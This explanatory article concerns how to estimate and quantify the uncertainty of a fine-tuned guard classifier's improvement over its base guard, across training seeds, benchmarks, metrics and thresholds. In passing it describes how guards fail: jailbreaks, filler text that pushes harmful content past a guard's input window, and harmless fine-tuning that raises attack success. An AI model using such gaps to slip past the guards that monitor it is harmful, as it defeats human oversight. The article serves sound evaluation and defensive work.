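# Comparing a base and a fine-tuned guard classifier: what to estimate and how to measure its uncertainty across training seeds and benchmarks

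## Guard classifiers, fine-tuning and the sources of error in a comparison

A guard classifier is a model that labels prompts to a language model, or responses from one, as safe or unsafe, so that the surrounding software can block the unsafe ones. Developers of chatbots and AI agents (language models that act through tools) run guard classifiers alongside the main model. They often fine-tune a guard, which means continuing its training on further examples, and then need to know whether the fine-tuned guard is better than the base guard they started from. The usual method is to score both on benchmarks, which are sets of labelled items (prompts, or prompts with responses), and subtract one score from the other. The difference is uncertain because running the same training recipe again, or testing on other items, would give a different number.

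### What a guard takes in and puts out

An input guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the main model. It can stop a jailbreak attempt (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) and save the cost of running the main model. An output guard checks the response before the user sees it, and catches harmful answers to harmless-looking requests. Some products screen only prompts or only responses, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. A single guard can also classify the prompt and response in one call.

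Many current guards are themselves language models and write their verdict as text. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced an early one, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that Meta tuned to sort prompts and responses into harm categories. Llama Guard 4 writes "safe" or "unsafe" followed by a code for the type of violation, while WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, answers yes or no to whether a request is harmful. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists the output formats of 14 guards, because anyone comparing them has to convert every answer into the same two labels.

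Other guards output a score between 0 and 1. They use a classification head, a small final layer added to the model, and a sigmoid function that converts its output to this range. The software flags an item when the score passes a threshold. The guards in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) work this way. DuoGuard, a small multilingual guard, produces twelve scores, one for each risk category, and Harsh and colleagues counted an item as unsafe if any of them exceeded 0.5. Evaluators can choose a different threshold. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own guard, gives results both at 0.5 and at the threshold where the guard wrongly flags 1% of safe items.

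Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in both forms. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), the generative version writes a label that software extracts by text matching, and the streaming version uses classification heads to judge a response token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) as the main model writes it. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the streaming version avoids false alarms by flagging a response only when it judges two tokens in a row problematic.

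A written verdict can also depend on a threshold. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. When Harsh and colleagues switched the 4-billion-parameter version from loose to strict mode, with the same weights, the share of unsafe items it caught rose from 46.75% to 83.97%, and the share of its flags that were correct fell from 89.12% to 68.79%. A study that ran its base guard in one mode and its fine-tuned guard in the other would mostly measure the effect of the mode.

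### Fine-tuning and the two kinds of base guard

A released guard reflects its maker's policy on what counts as unsafe, which may not suit the next user. Meta warns in the *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card that comparing guards is not straightforward because their policies differ. A company with a different policy can tune the guard on its own examples. Others tune for a specialised domain such as clinical dialogue, for a language with little coverage in the original training data, or for attacks that appeared after the release. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard in production that its operators keep retraining against new threats. They track its results on six public benchmarks in Chinese and English across training rounds, in case the new training damages its existing abilities.

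"Base" can mean two things in this literature. Sometimes it means an untuned language model instructed to act as a classifier. Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models this way, with its own short prompt, and labelled the results exploratory. Comparing such a model with its fine-tuned version tests whether guard training works at all. A large gain would not be very surprising, since the untuned model has not been trained for this task and may not even keep to the answer format.

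In other studies the base guard is a released guard that already performs well on the kinds of test its makers had in mind, so further tuning can improve some results and worsen others. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several formats, such as a prompt, a response, a longer conversation or a log of what one or more agents did. They scored it by F1, which is high only when a guard catches most unsafe items and most of its flags are correct. On three benchmarks in unfamiliar formats F1 rose by 45.12 points on average, and on PolicyGuardBench, where the guard must apply a policy supplied with the item, it rose from 4.26 to 64.78. On eight standard prompt and response tests F1 changed by −0.35 points on average. Six of the eight scores fell, and none of the eight moved by much more than a point. The main results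 give only one figure per test, which is not enough to tell a small real loss from noise.

### Loss from harmless fine-tuning

The loss could be large. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three released guards (WildGuard, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0-2B and Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B). They trained each on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. The examples were harmless and had no safety labels. Training ran for three epochs (passes through the data), or fewer than 200 updates at their batch size, and changed only a small set of added weights. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to sort the outputs into refusals, compliance and ambiguous cases.

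| Guard | Refusals before | Refusals after | Ambiguous before | Ambiguous after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |

For WildGuard, Hossain and colleagues also measured attack success on four public collections of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Attack success rose on all four, and the overall rate went from 9.2% to 17.1%. They report one result for each guard in each condition. They mention no repeat runs with other training seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the order of the data), and they give no uncertainty interval for any figure.

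There are reasons to doubt the keyword measure. Llama Guard 3 produced ambiguous outputs for 90% of the prompts before tuning, and since it is trained to output a safety label, the keywords probably missed most of its verdicts. Its refusal rate also rose after tuning, against the general trend. The test had no harmless prompts, so a guard that refused everything would have scored 100%. Alpaca also trains a model to answer instructions, and a guard that starts answering prompts instead of classifying them is useless in practice. But it may have lost only its output format and still be able to tell harmful from harmless.

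Hossain and colleagues argue that the damage extends to the model's internal representations, because the distance between harmful and harmless prompts in Granite Guardian's last layer fell from 12.19 to 0.00. Several of their other internal measures for that guard also dropped to exactly zero. These results could reflect either a total collapse or a training run that failed numerically, and a second seed would have helped to tell these apart.

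### The statistical terms

A guard's scores are calculated from a confusion table, which counts items by their true label and the guard's verdict. Harsh and colleagues ran their 14 guards on 79,331 prompts. For Qwen3Guard, with "controversial" counted as unsafe, the cells of the table held the following shares of all items.

| | Verdict: safe | Verdict: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 24.4% | 20.9% |
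| Truly unsafe | 8.8% | 46.0% |

Recall, the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, is 46.0 out of 54.8, or 84%. The false-positive rate, the share of safe items that it flags, is 20.9 out of 45.3, or 46%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 46.0 out of 66.9, or 69%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 76%. According to *TRACE* (2026), another guard benchmark, false positives block safe content and make the product worse for its users, while misses expose users to unsafe content.

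The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, stated before any data are collected. For WildGuard, it might be the average change in refusal rate on a given kind of harmful prompt, over all possible runs of the Alpaca recipe. The estimator is the rule for calculating an answer from data. Here, it is the refusal rate after tuning minus the rate before, on 20 prompts and one run. The estimate is the resulting number, −30 percentage points.

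Another 20 prompts would have given a different estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across repeats of the measurement with new prompts. For a share p measured on n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeats. In large samples, it extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, reports a margin of about ±2.6 percentage points for accuracies near 50%. With 20 prompts, the same formula gives ±22 percentage points.

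Wilson's formula, which behaves better in small samples, puts WildGuard's refusal rate between 18% and 57% before the Alpaca tuning and between 1% and 24% after it. These ranges overlap, but the guard was tested on the same prompts both times, so a paired analysis might estimate the change more precisely. Granite Guardian's ranges are 64% to 95% before tuning and 0% to 16% after, so chance in which prompts were sampled is not a plausible explanation for its drop, though the training seed could still be one.

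A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference. In the *UniGuard* results, six of the eight tests showed a fall. If rises and falls were equally likely and the tests independent, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 74/256, or about 0.29. The result is weak evidence of a loss, but it isn't evidence of no loss either, because eight tests can easily miss a small one.

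### What could have come out differently

Any comparison of a base and a fine-tuned guard depends on the test items, the training seed and the choice of benchmarks. A new sample of items would contain different hard cases and shift both guards' scores. A new seed would produce a different fine-tuned guard from the same recipe and data, and sometimes the difference would be noticeable. Other benchmarks would test other harms, formats and labelling policies, on which the effect of fine-tuning may be larger, smaller or reversed.

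The average gain in *UniGuard* depends a lot on the choice of benchmarks. For the same pair of models, it is 45.12 points over the three unfamiliar benchmarks and −0.35 over the eight standard tests, and an equal-weight average of all eleven would be about 12.

An interval covers only the sources of error built into it. Work on image recognition is sometimes more explicit about this than work on guards. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents in video, resamples its 71 test videos to gauge the effect of the test set, and separately retrains two of its models with three seeds to gauge the effect of training. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports intervals over four seeds and warns that they don't account for the choice of its 31 test photographs or for new locations.

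### Current practice in guard evaluation

A typical guard benchmark gives each of many released models a single score. Artificial Analysis averaged F1 over three datasets with equal weight, so ToxicChat counts for a third of the score even though it supplies 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts. (NVIDIA, its partner in the study, makes several of the guards tested.) Harsh and colleagues pooled their items, and 67,521 of the 79,331 come from RealToxicityPrompts. Both teams ran language-model guards at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next token. This removes most of the randomness in the verdicts, but not the randomness from selecting the items or from the training run that produced the guard.

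Harsh and colleagues rank their guards by recall and give no intervals for the scores. With 43,393 unsafe items, the margin of sampling error on each guard's recall would be under half a percentage point, so a new sample from the same pool would barely change the wider gaps between guards. A pool with a different mix of datasets could change them more. For example, Qwen3Guard, which ranked first overall, caught every harmful prompt from HarmBench but only 54.55% of those from StrongREJECT, where WildGuard caught them all.

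The term "average F1" needs a definition. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares fifteen guards on a suite built from 44 datasets, uses three versions of F1. On one robustness test, the same guard scores 0.866 on F1 averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, and 0.852 on F1 for the unsafe class alone. That 0.014 gap is larger than many of the improvements that fine-tuning studies claim.

One training run per guard is enough for someone choosing among released guards, since each has a single set of weights, but a claim that a training method improves guards needs more than one. Some studies measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test items. *OSGuard* (2026), which tests guards for agents that operate a computer, used a paired bootstrap, redrawing the items with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating the difference between two models each time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led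 GPT 5.1 by 16.6 ± 5.9 points of accuracy. GPT 5.1 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.1 ± 6.2 points, so the true difference could well be zero.

Fewer papers repeat the training. In *RealGuard*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) further tuned released GuardReasoner models at three sizes and ran their recipe with three seeds. At 3 billion parameters, mean F1 over three tasks rose from 82.52 to 84.28, a gain far larger than the standard deviation of 0.20 between seeds. On one of those tasks, judging whether a user's request is harmful, F1 rose from 80.81 to 81.29 with a standard deviation of 0.90, so a single run could easily have shown a loss.

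## Defining the quantity to be estimated

The question "Did fine-tuning improve the guard?" can have one answer for a fine-tuning recipe and another for a particular guard trained with it. An evaluator has to define the estimand before seeing the scores, because otherwise they could pick whichever of the two gives the more flattering result.

### The estimands framework

Drug trials have the same difficulty. In a cancer trial, some patients switch to another medicine before the end. The trial can estimate how patients fare after doctors assign them the new drug, whatever they take later, or how they would have fared if nobody had switched. Both questions are reasonable, and their answers can differ widely. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline for drug regulators and companies, calls for planners to choose the question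 before they design the trial.

Binette and Reiter (2024) adapted the guideline to AI in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*. The evaluator first states the purpose of the evaluation and its subject, which can be a trained model or a training algorithm. The evaluator then defines the estimand, which has four parts: the population, how the data are obtained and their faults handled, the metric, and how the metric is aggregated. After that, the evaluator chooses an estimator and a method for quantifying its uncertainty. Finally, the evaluator reports these choices openly, so that readers don't have to search for them in footnotes and caveats.

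Binette and Reiter treat the models as the subject of the evaluation, so they don't list the two conditions being compared as a separate part. ICH includes the conditions in the estimand, which suits a before-and-after comparison better. Applied to guards, the parts are as follows.

| Part of the estimand | In a drug trial | In a guard comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients with a stated condition | Items of a stated kind, such as English jailbreak prompts |
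| Conditions compared | The new drug and the alternative | The fine-tuned guard and the base guard, each with its prompt template and threshold |
| Outcome | A symptom score for each patient | Whether the verdict on each item matches its label |
| Irregular events | Stopping the drug or adding another | An unreadable verdict, a truncated prompt, a failed training run |
| Summary measure | Difference in mean scores | Difference in balanced accuracy, averaged over training seeds |

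If the population of prompts is defined vaguely, the ranking of two models can reverse depending on which prompts are included. Binette and Reiter looked at Format-Following, a benchmark that tests whether language models keep to a requested layout. Llama 2 7B beat Mistral 7B on the easy questions, with success rates of 88% and 80%, but lost on the hard ones, 36% to 45%. Which model does better overall therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, which the benchmark's name doesn't specify. "Jailbreak prompts" is just as imprecise, because a collection may contain mostly crude attacks or mostly subtle ones.

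The outcome also has to be defined carefully, because the labels are themselves a measurement. In an earlier project, Binette and colleagues evaluated a system that groups patents by inventor. Their annotators started from the system's groupings and corrected the errors they noticed, so the score measured the distance between the system's output and a corrected version of it. Binette and Reiter argue that the team should have stated this as the estimand instead of mentioning it as a possible bias.

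Guard benchmarks have a similar problem. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard that checks responses as the main model writes them, and reports a review of 3,107 benchmark errors made by an intermediate version. It attributes 19.4% of the errors to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences between HaloGuard's policy and the benchmark's, with some errors counted under two causes. A guard's accuracy on a benchmark is its agreement with the labels, so a fine-tuned guard can lose points for correctly classifying a mislabeled example.

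### Unreadable verdicts, truncated prompts and failed runs

ICH uses the term "intercurrent events" for events that occur after treatment begins and affect either the meaning or the existence of a measurement. It distinguishes them from missing data, which are measurements that were needed for the trial but not collected. For guards, a malformed verdict is an intercurrent event because the guard would also produce it in the product. A verdict lost to a server crash is missing data, and the evaluator can rerun the item.

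ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each defines a different estimand. The composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. For a guard, this means scoring an unreadable verdict by how the surrounding software would handle it. If the software blocks the item, the verdict counts as "unsafe", which is a true positive on a harmful item and a false positive on a harmless one. If the software lets the item through, the verdict counts as "safe".

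How we count unreadable verdicts can affect a guard's score as much as fine-tuning does. Suppose a guard gives no readable verdict on 8 of 200 harmful prompts. Counting these as catches rather than misses raises its recall by 4 percentage points and its balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of unsafe items caught and the share of safe items let through) by 2.

A hypothetical strategy estimates what the verdict would have been if the guard had followed its format. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, does something close to this. It compares the probabilities of the "safe" and "unsafe" label tokens at the position where the label belongs. If their combined probability is too low, the run counts as a format failure and gives no result. The position matters because WildGuard writes other tokens before its verdict, so measuring at the first token would compare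 two labels that the model was very unlikely to produce there.

Another option is to query the model again when its output is malformed. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) did this up to three times for its judge model. Doing the same for a guard would estimate the guard's performance with retries, which is the right quantity only if the product also retries. At temperature 0, a retry will usually return the same malformed text.

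Many evaluators drop items with unreadable replies, sometimes unintentionally. In one experiment, the code for *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening for AI agents, counted an unreadable reply as no alarm. In another, it removed the case from the denominator, which excluded an entire model, DeepSeek-v4-flash. ICH warns against comparing subsets formed by what happened under each treatment, because the subsets may contain different kinds of patient. If the base guard gives unreadable replies to long prompts and the fine-tuned guard gives them to foreign-language prompts, dropping those replies means the two guards are scored on different prompts.

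Both guards can classify the same item, whereas a patient can usually take only one of two treatments at a time. The evaluator can therefore keep just the items on which both guards gave a verdict. These items form a principal stratum, ICH's term for a group defined by what would happen under each treatment. The result then covers only those items, and readers also need to know how many the evaluator dropped.

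A faulty parser (the code that turns a guard's text into a label) produces the same symptoms as a faulty guard. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), a study of language models that classify security logs, reports that the evaluation script finishes without an error and that the fault can be found only by comparing the raw outputs with what the parser was written to handle. This is a particular risk after fine-tuning. If training changes the output format, a parser written for the base guard can make a harmless change of wording look like a loss of accuracy.

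For truncated prompts, the natural choice is ICH's treatment policy strategy, which uses the outcome whether or not truncation occurred. The item keeps its label, and if the harmful passage was in the part that was cut off, the guard has missed it. How the software handles long inputs then becomes part of the condition being compared. Lenin and colleagues trained their guard on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens and score longer responses in two windows, one at the start and one at the end, because an attacker could use filler to push the harmful part outside a single window. If the base guard had only the first window, some of the measured gain would come from the second window rather than from training.

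Failed runs affect the recipe, not single items. Lenin and colleagues found that initializing their classification head with the usual random values made the guard collapse to the same prediction every time. They avoided this by initializing the head to zero. A collapsed guard has a balanced accuracy of 50%. If the base guard scored 85%, one collapsed run among five would by itself lower the average difference by 7 points.

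Whether to include such a run depends on the recipe's instructions. If the recipe has no rule for failures, the collapse is one of its possible results and belongs in the average. If it includes a check on the training data and an instruction to restart after a collapse, the estimand is the average over runs that pass the check. An evaluator who discards a run because of its benchmark scores is estimating a different quantity and will make the recipe look better than it is.

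### The average effect of the recipe

For a benchmark b, the main estimand is

δ_b = E_s[M_b(f_s)] − M_b(f_0)

Here f_0 is the base guard, f_s is the guard the recipe produces with training seed s, and M_b is the metric on benchmark b. E_s is the average over all seeds the recipe could have used. The estimator replaces that average with the mean over the seeds used in the study.

The seed controls different things in different recipes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The seed set the starting values of one of these matrices and the order of the training data, while the data, settings and number of steps stayed the same. Before this experiment, the project had compared recipes using one run of each and had assumed, without testing it, that a second run would give the same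 score.

The definition matches one that Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) give in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained the language model BERT 25 times so that they could separate claims about an artifact (one set of weights) from claims about the procedure that produces such weights, and they summarised the procedure by its average performance over seeds. One of their designs compares this average with a fixed baseline, so that only the new models vary. This design suits a released base guard, which has only one set of weights. A study that trained several base guards and fine-tuned each one would use another of their designs, which pairs every fine-tuned model with the model it came from.

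Liu and colleagues used the fixed-baseline form for RealGuard. Besides the gain at 3 billion parameters, they found mean F1 gains over the released GuardReasoner models of 1.21 points at 1 billion and 0.96 at 8 billion, and all nine runs scored above their starting point. The comparison treats the three GuardReasoner scores as fixed, so these gains apply to those three starting points and may not carry over to other guards.

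The tuning data are also part of the recipe. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) defines a learning algorithm's performance as an average over both random states and fresh training sets of the same size. δ_b is narrower because it covers only reruns on the same data. A company that follows the same instructions but collects its own examples will see more variation than the training seeds alone produce.

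Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, give a rule for deciding which settings to average over. If the reported result doesn't name a setting, and any value of it could stand in for any other, the evaluator averages over it. If the result names the setting, each value has its own estimand. People report a recipe's accuracy on jailbreaks, for example, but not its accuracy with a particular seed, so the definition averages over seeds and keeps a separate value for each benchmark.

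Averaging over a setting, such as the number of solved examples in the prompt, can hide a change in which model scores higher. Li and Ni compared Qwen2-1.5B with Llama-3.2-3B on science questions. Qwen2 trailed by 3.8 points with no solved examples in the prompt and led by 16.6 with two, so the average put it 6.4 points ahead. Averaging over benchmarks can hide the same kind of reversal, and it also requires choosing how to weight them.

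### An invented example

In this invented example, a team fine-tunes a released guard five times with the same recipe and data, using training seeds 1 to 5. It scores the base guard and the five fine-tuned guards on four benchmarks. Benchmark A is a held-out split of the tuning data, B covers other harms, and C consists of jailbreaks. D has 200 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 harmful counterparts. No run fails, and every guard gives a readable verdict on every item.

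The table shows the fine-tuned guard's balanced accuracy minus the base guard's, in percentage points. The last column is the standard error of the mean due to the choice of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | Standard error from items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: held-out tuning data | 2,000 | +6 | +5 | +7 | +5.5 | +6.5 | +6.0 | 0.7 |
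| B: other harms | 1,000 | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| C: jailbreaks | 1,000 | −2 | −5 | 0 | −4 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.0 |
| D: harmless look-alikes and harmful counterparts | 400 | −3 | −9 | +1 | −6 | −3 | −4.0 | 1.7 |

The means are the estimates of δ_b. The recipe clearly helps on data like its own, does little for other harms, and seems to hurt performance on C and D. D has 400 items, so each wrong verdict lowers the score by a quarter of a point, and a mean of −4.0 is an average of 16 extra errors per run. The guard from seed 2 made 36 more errors than the base guard, and the one from seed 3 made 4 fewer.

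The spread on D is wide compared with some real results. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports standard deviations across three seeds of 0.10 to 2.32 F1 points for a guard called ARBITER, depending on the training data, task and test set. The five differences on D have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. The metrics differ and three seeds give only a rough figure, but the gap is a reason not to treat D as typical.

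### One checkpoint, the best seed or a selected seed

A study that reports "the improvement on D" could mean any of four quantities.

| Quantity | Formula | Estimate on D |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the recipe | E_s[M_b(f_s)] − M_b(f_0) | −4.0 |
| One released checkpoint, from seed r | M_b(f_r) − M_b(f_0) | −9 if r is seed 2, +1 if r is seed 3 |
| Best of K seeds | E[highest M_b(f_s) among K seeds] − M_b(f_0) | +1 for K = 5 |
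| Seed v, chosen from K seeds by validation score | E[M_b(f_v)] − M_b(f_0) | +1 if validation picks seed 3 |

Eve and colleagues distinguish decision functions, which are trained predictors with fixed weights, from the learning algorithms that produce them. They note that comparing decision functions may be enough for deployment, while machine-learning research studies learning algorithms. A company about to deploy one checkpoint needs the difference for that checkpoint. If it came from seed 3, the −9 from seed 2 and the mean of −4.0 are irrelevant to the company.

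HaloGuard 2.0 is a checkpoint of this kind. Lenin and colleagues trained a base guard, fine-tuned a copy on 106,043 corrective responses, and released the equal-weight average of the base weights and the fine-tuned weights from step 9,000 of 9,942. Average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 for the base guard to 83.6 for the released one. Anyone who downloads the released guard gets this improvement on those benchmarks, but it is only one result from which to predict how the two-phase method would work on a different guard or with another seed.

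A researcher who recommends a recipe needs δ_b, because readers will run it with their own seeds. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that a ranking based on one seed can reverse when more seeds are added. It compares two methods, RepNoise and BECON, for making an open-weight model harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes, and a lower harmful score is better. In the main results, which came from one seed, RepNoise scored 15.74 after a 20-epoch attack and BECON scored 27.47. With two more seeds, RepNoise scored 44.35 and 36.91, while BECON stayed below 25. The averages over all three seeds are 32.33 for RepNoise and 25.55 for BECON.

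In a second attack, with a different learning rate, BECON again did better with two of the three seeds, but one very good run gave RepNoise a slightly lower average (32.68 against 33.43). δ_b uses the average, so a reader who will train only once may also want to know how often a run improves on the base guard, as one run in five did on D.

In other cases the seed changes the size of an effect but not its direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning of several language models with five seeds, and harmfulness exceeded the original model's every time. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, tuned for four epochs on the public instruction dataset Dolly, had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. One run would have been enough to show that safety had fallen, but not to estimate reliably by how much.

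Some deployers, such as the operators of the regularly retrained guard in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, also need the recipe average. Each round of retraining produces a new checkpoint, and a good result for the current one gives limited assurance about the next.

The best of K seeds is harder to justify, because its value rises with K even when the recipe stays the same. Averaged over all subsets of the five runs on D, the expected best is −1.7 for two seeds, −0.6 for three and +0.2 for four, and the best of all five is +1. A team can therefore turn a loss into a gain by training more seeds and reporting the best run. That run's score is also likely to be too high, because part of its lead may be luck on the 400 items. A study that reports a best run should at least give K.

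Choosing the seed on validation data is legitimate if those data are separate from the benchmarks. Eve and colleagues treat such selection as part of the learning algorithm, as long as it uses only the training data. "Train five guards and keep the one with the highest validation score" is then a separate training procedure, which takes five times as much compute as training one guard.

If the team in the example chose its seed on another held-out split of the tuning data, and the seeds ranked there as they do on A, it would release seed 3 and gain a point on D. But seed 3 leads seed 5 by only half a point on A, so a different validation set could have put seed 5 first, with a result of −3 on D. Seeds that do well on A also tend to do well on D in this example, but that may not hold for a real recipe. Five runs also give only one outcome of the whole procedure of training five seeds and choosing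 one, so the team would need several batches of five to estimate the average outcome.

### These items or items like these

The metric M_b can mean either the score on the benchmark's own items or the expected score on the population they came from. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), a study of how to evaluate language models from stored outputs, makes the same distinction. It calls the score computed from the stored outputs a "finite cached target", which approximates a "superpopulation estimand" that nobody observes directly.

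On the 400 prompts in D, the guard from seed 2 made 36 more errors than the base guard. If both guards give the same verdicts every time they run, this difference is exact and needs no interval. A claim that the seed 2 guard is worse on prompts like those in D does need an interval, because another 400 prompts would have given a different number. A claim about the recipe has seed uncertainty even on the prompts in D, because the team ran only five of the possible seeds.

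| | On exactly these items | On items like these |
|---|---|---|
| One released checkpoint | No uncertainty if verdicts are repeatable | Uncertainty from items |
| Average of the recipe | Uncertainty from seeds | Uncertainty from items and seeds |

The standard errors in the example belong to the right-hand column. They measure the variation expected from testing the same five guards on new items, excluding any variation from training with five new seeds.

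The narrower question is sometimes the right one. For example, a company may keep a list of prompts that its guard must always block, or a contract may specify a benchmark and a minimum score. Most published claims are broader, such as that a guard has become better at stopping jailbreaks, and these claims need to specify which jailbreaks they cover. Binette and Reiter cite Davis's recommendation that benchmark builders use a well-defined and replicable method, so that a score can support a claim about problems with stated characteristics.

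In the example, "items like these" has a clear meaning for A if the team split its data at random, because the population is then whatever source the tuning data came from. The meaning is less clear for C, because someone collected its 1,000 jailbreaks, perhaps from public forums in a particular month, and attackers have since changed their methods. The standard error of 1.0 covers only the variation from sampling prompts from that source, and next year's attacks could give a very different result.

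The answers to the two questions can also differ because of the training data. Lenin and colleagues built their corrective data partly from the errors that a guard made on the six benchmarks they report. They screened out new examples that nearly duplicated any of the 12,347 benchmark items, so the guard did not train on the test. Still, they aimed the training at weaknesses that those items had exposed, and the gain could be smaller on new items of the same kind. They also tested the guard's thresholds by choosing them on one half of each benchmark and scoring the other half, which gave an average F1 of 83.3 against 83.6. That check covers only the thresholds, because the errors behind the corrective data could have come from either half.

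## Choosing the metric and the decision threshold

In the definition of δ_b, M_b can be any metric. The evaluator has to choose one to complete the estimand, because the same verdicts can show a gain on one metric and a loss on another. Most metrics also depend on the operating point, which is the score threshold at which a guard flags an item and the resulting error rates. The evaluator therefore also has to fix a rule for setting the threshold.

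### Metrics and the share of unsafe items

The common metrics below use r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and π for the share of unsafe items in the benchmark.

| Metric | Formula | Changes with π? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | πr / (πr + (1 − π)f) | Yes |
| F1 | 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f) | Yes |
| Accuracy | πr + (1 − π)(1 − f) | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | (r + 1 − f) / 2 | No |
| ROC-AUC | P(a random unsafe item outscores a random safe one), counting ties as half | No |
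| AUPRC | Σ (r_k − r_{k−1}) × precision_k, over thresholds k from highest to lowest | Yes |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A "No" in the table applies when only the mix of safe and unsafe items changes. If the unsafe items also get harder, every metric changes.

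Suppose a guard catches 85% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, on two benchmarks of 2,000 items each.

| | 50% unsafe | 7% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items caught | 850 of 1,000 | 119 of 140 |
| Safe items flagged | 100 of 1,000 | 186 of 1,860 |
| Precision | 89% | 39% |
| F1 | 87% | 53% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The guard has the same error rates on both benchmarks, but its F1 is 34 points lower on the second because false positives outnumber true positives there.

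When nearly all items are unsafe, F1 hides false alarms instead. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports an F1 of 97.85 and a false-positive rate of 9.05% for a guard called LR-Guard on WildJailbreak. The guard's precision and recall imply that about 90% of the items were unsafe. On such a test, a guard that flags everything has an F1 of about 95, from the formula 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe items. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same baseline to evaluate a detector that outputs probabilities.

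AUPRC's baseline also depends on π, since a random ranking scores about π. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that this dependence is undesirable when comparing models. ROC-AUC avoids it, but *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out that ROC curves show little about precision. An operator whose staff review every flag needs to know the precision on the product's own traffic, and can calculate it from r, f and the share of that traffic that is unsafe.

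### When fine-tuning only moves the threshold

The main problem in these comparisons is that fine-tuning often makes a guard flag items more readily. This raises both recall and over-refusal (flagging harmless items as unsafe), even if the guard has become no better at telling unsafe items from harmless ones.

Suppose, for example, that a guard's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for safe items and 2 for unsafe ones. The guard flags any item that scores above 1.5. Fine-tuning adds 0.5 to every score and changes nothing else.

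| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| False-positive rate | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| F1 with 50% unsafe | 78.7% | 84.1% |
| F1 with 7% unsafe | 53.6% | 42.6% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.921 | 0.921 |

The operator could have obtained the results in the "after" column without any training by lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0. Using balanced accuracy doesn't avoid this problem. It rose by 3 points because it still depends on the threshold, even though it removes the effect of the benchmark's class mix.

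*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found a similar effect in the opposite direction, in language models that check reasoning for errors. When given a record of earlier audits and repairs, the models raised fewer false alarms but also caught slightly fewer real errors. Balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations tested. The study still attributes the change to a moved threshold because it detected no gain in discrimination, though it could have missed a small one.

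Training can be designed to limit the shift. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a fine-tuned guard wrongly flagged nearly 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test for over-refusal, against 0 to 4% for untrained guards. A second version was also trained on 450 safe requests that contained a harm-related word, with a penalty for moving harmless items' scores away from the original guard's. Its false-positive rate was 4.8%. This version combined both changes, so the result doesn't show which helped.

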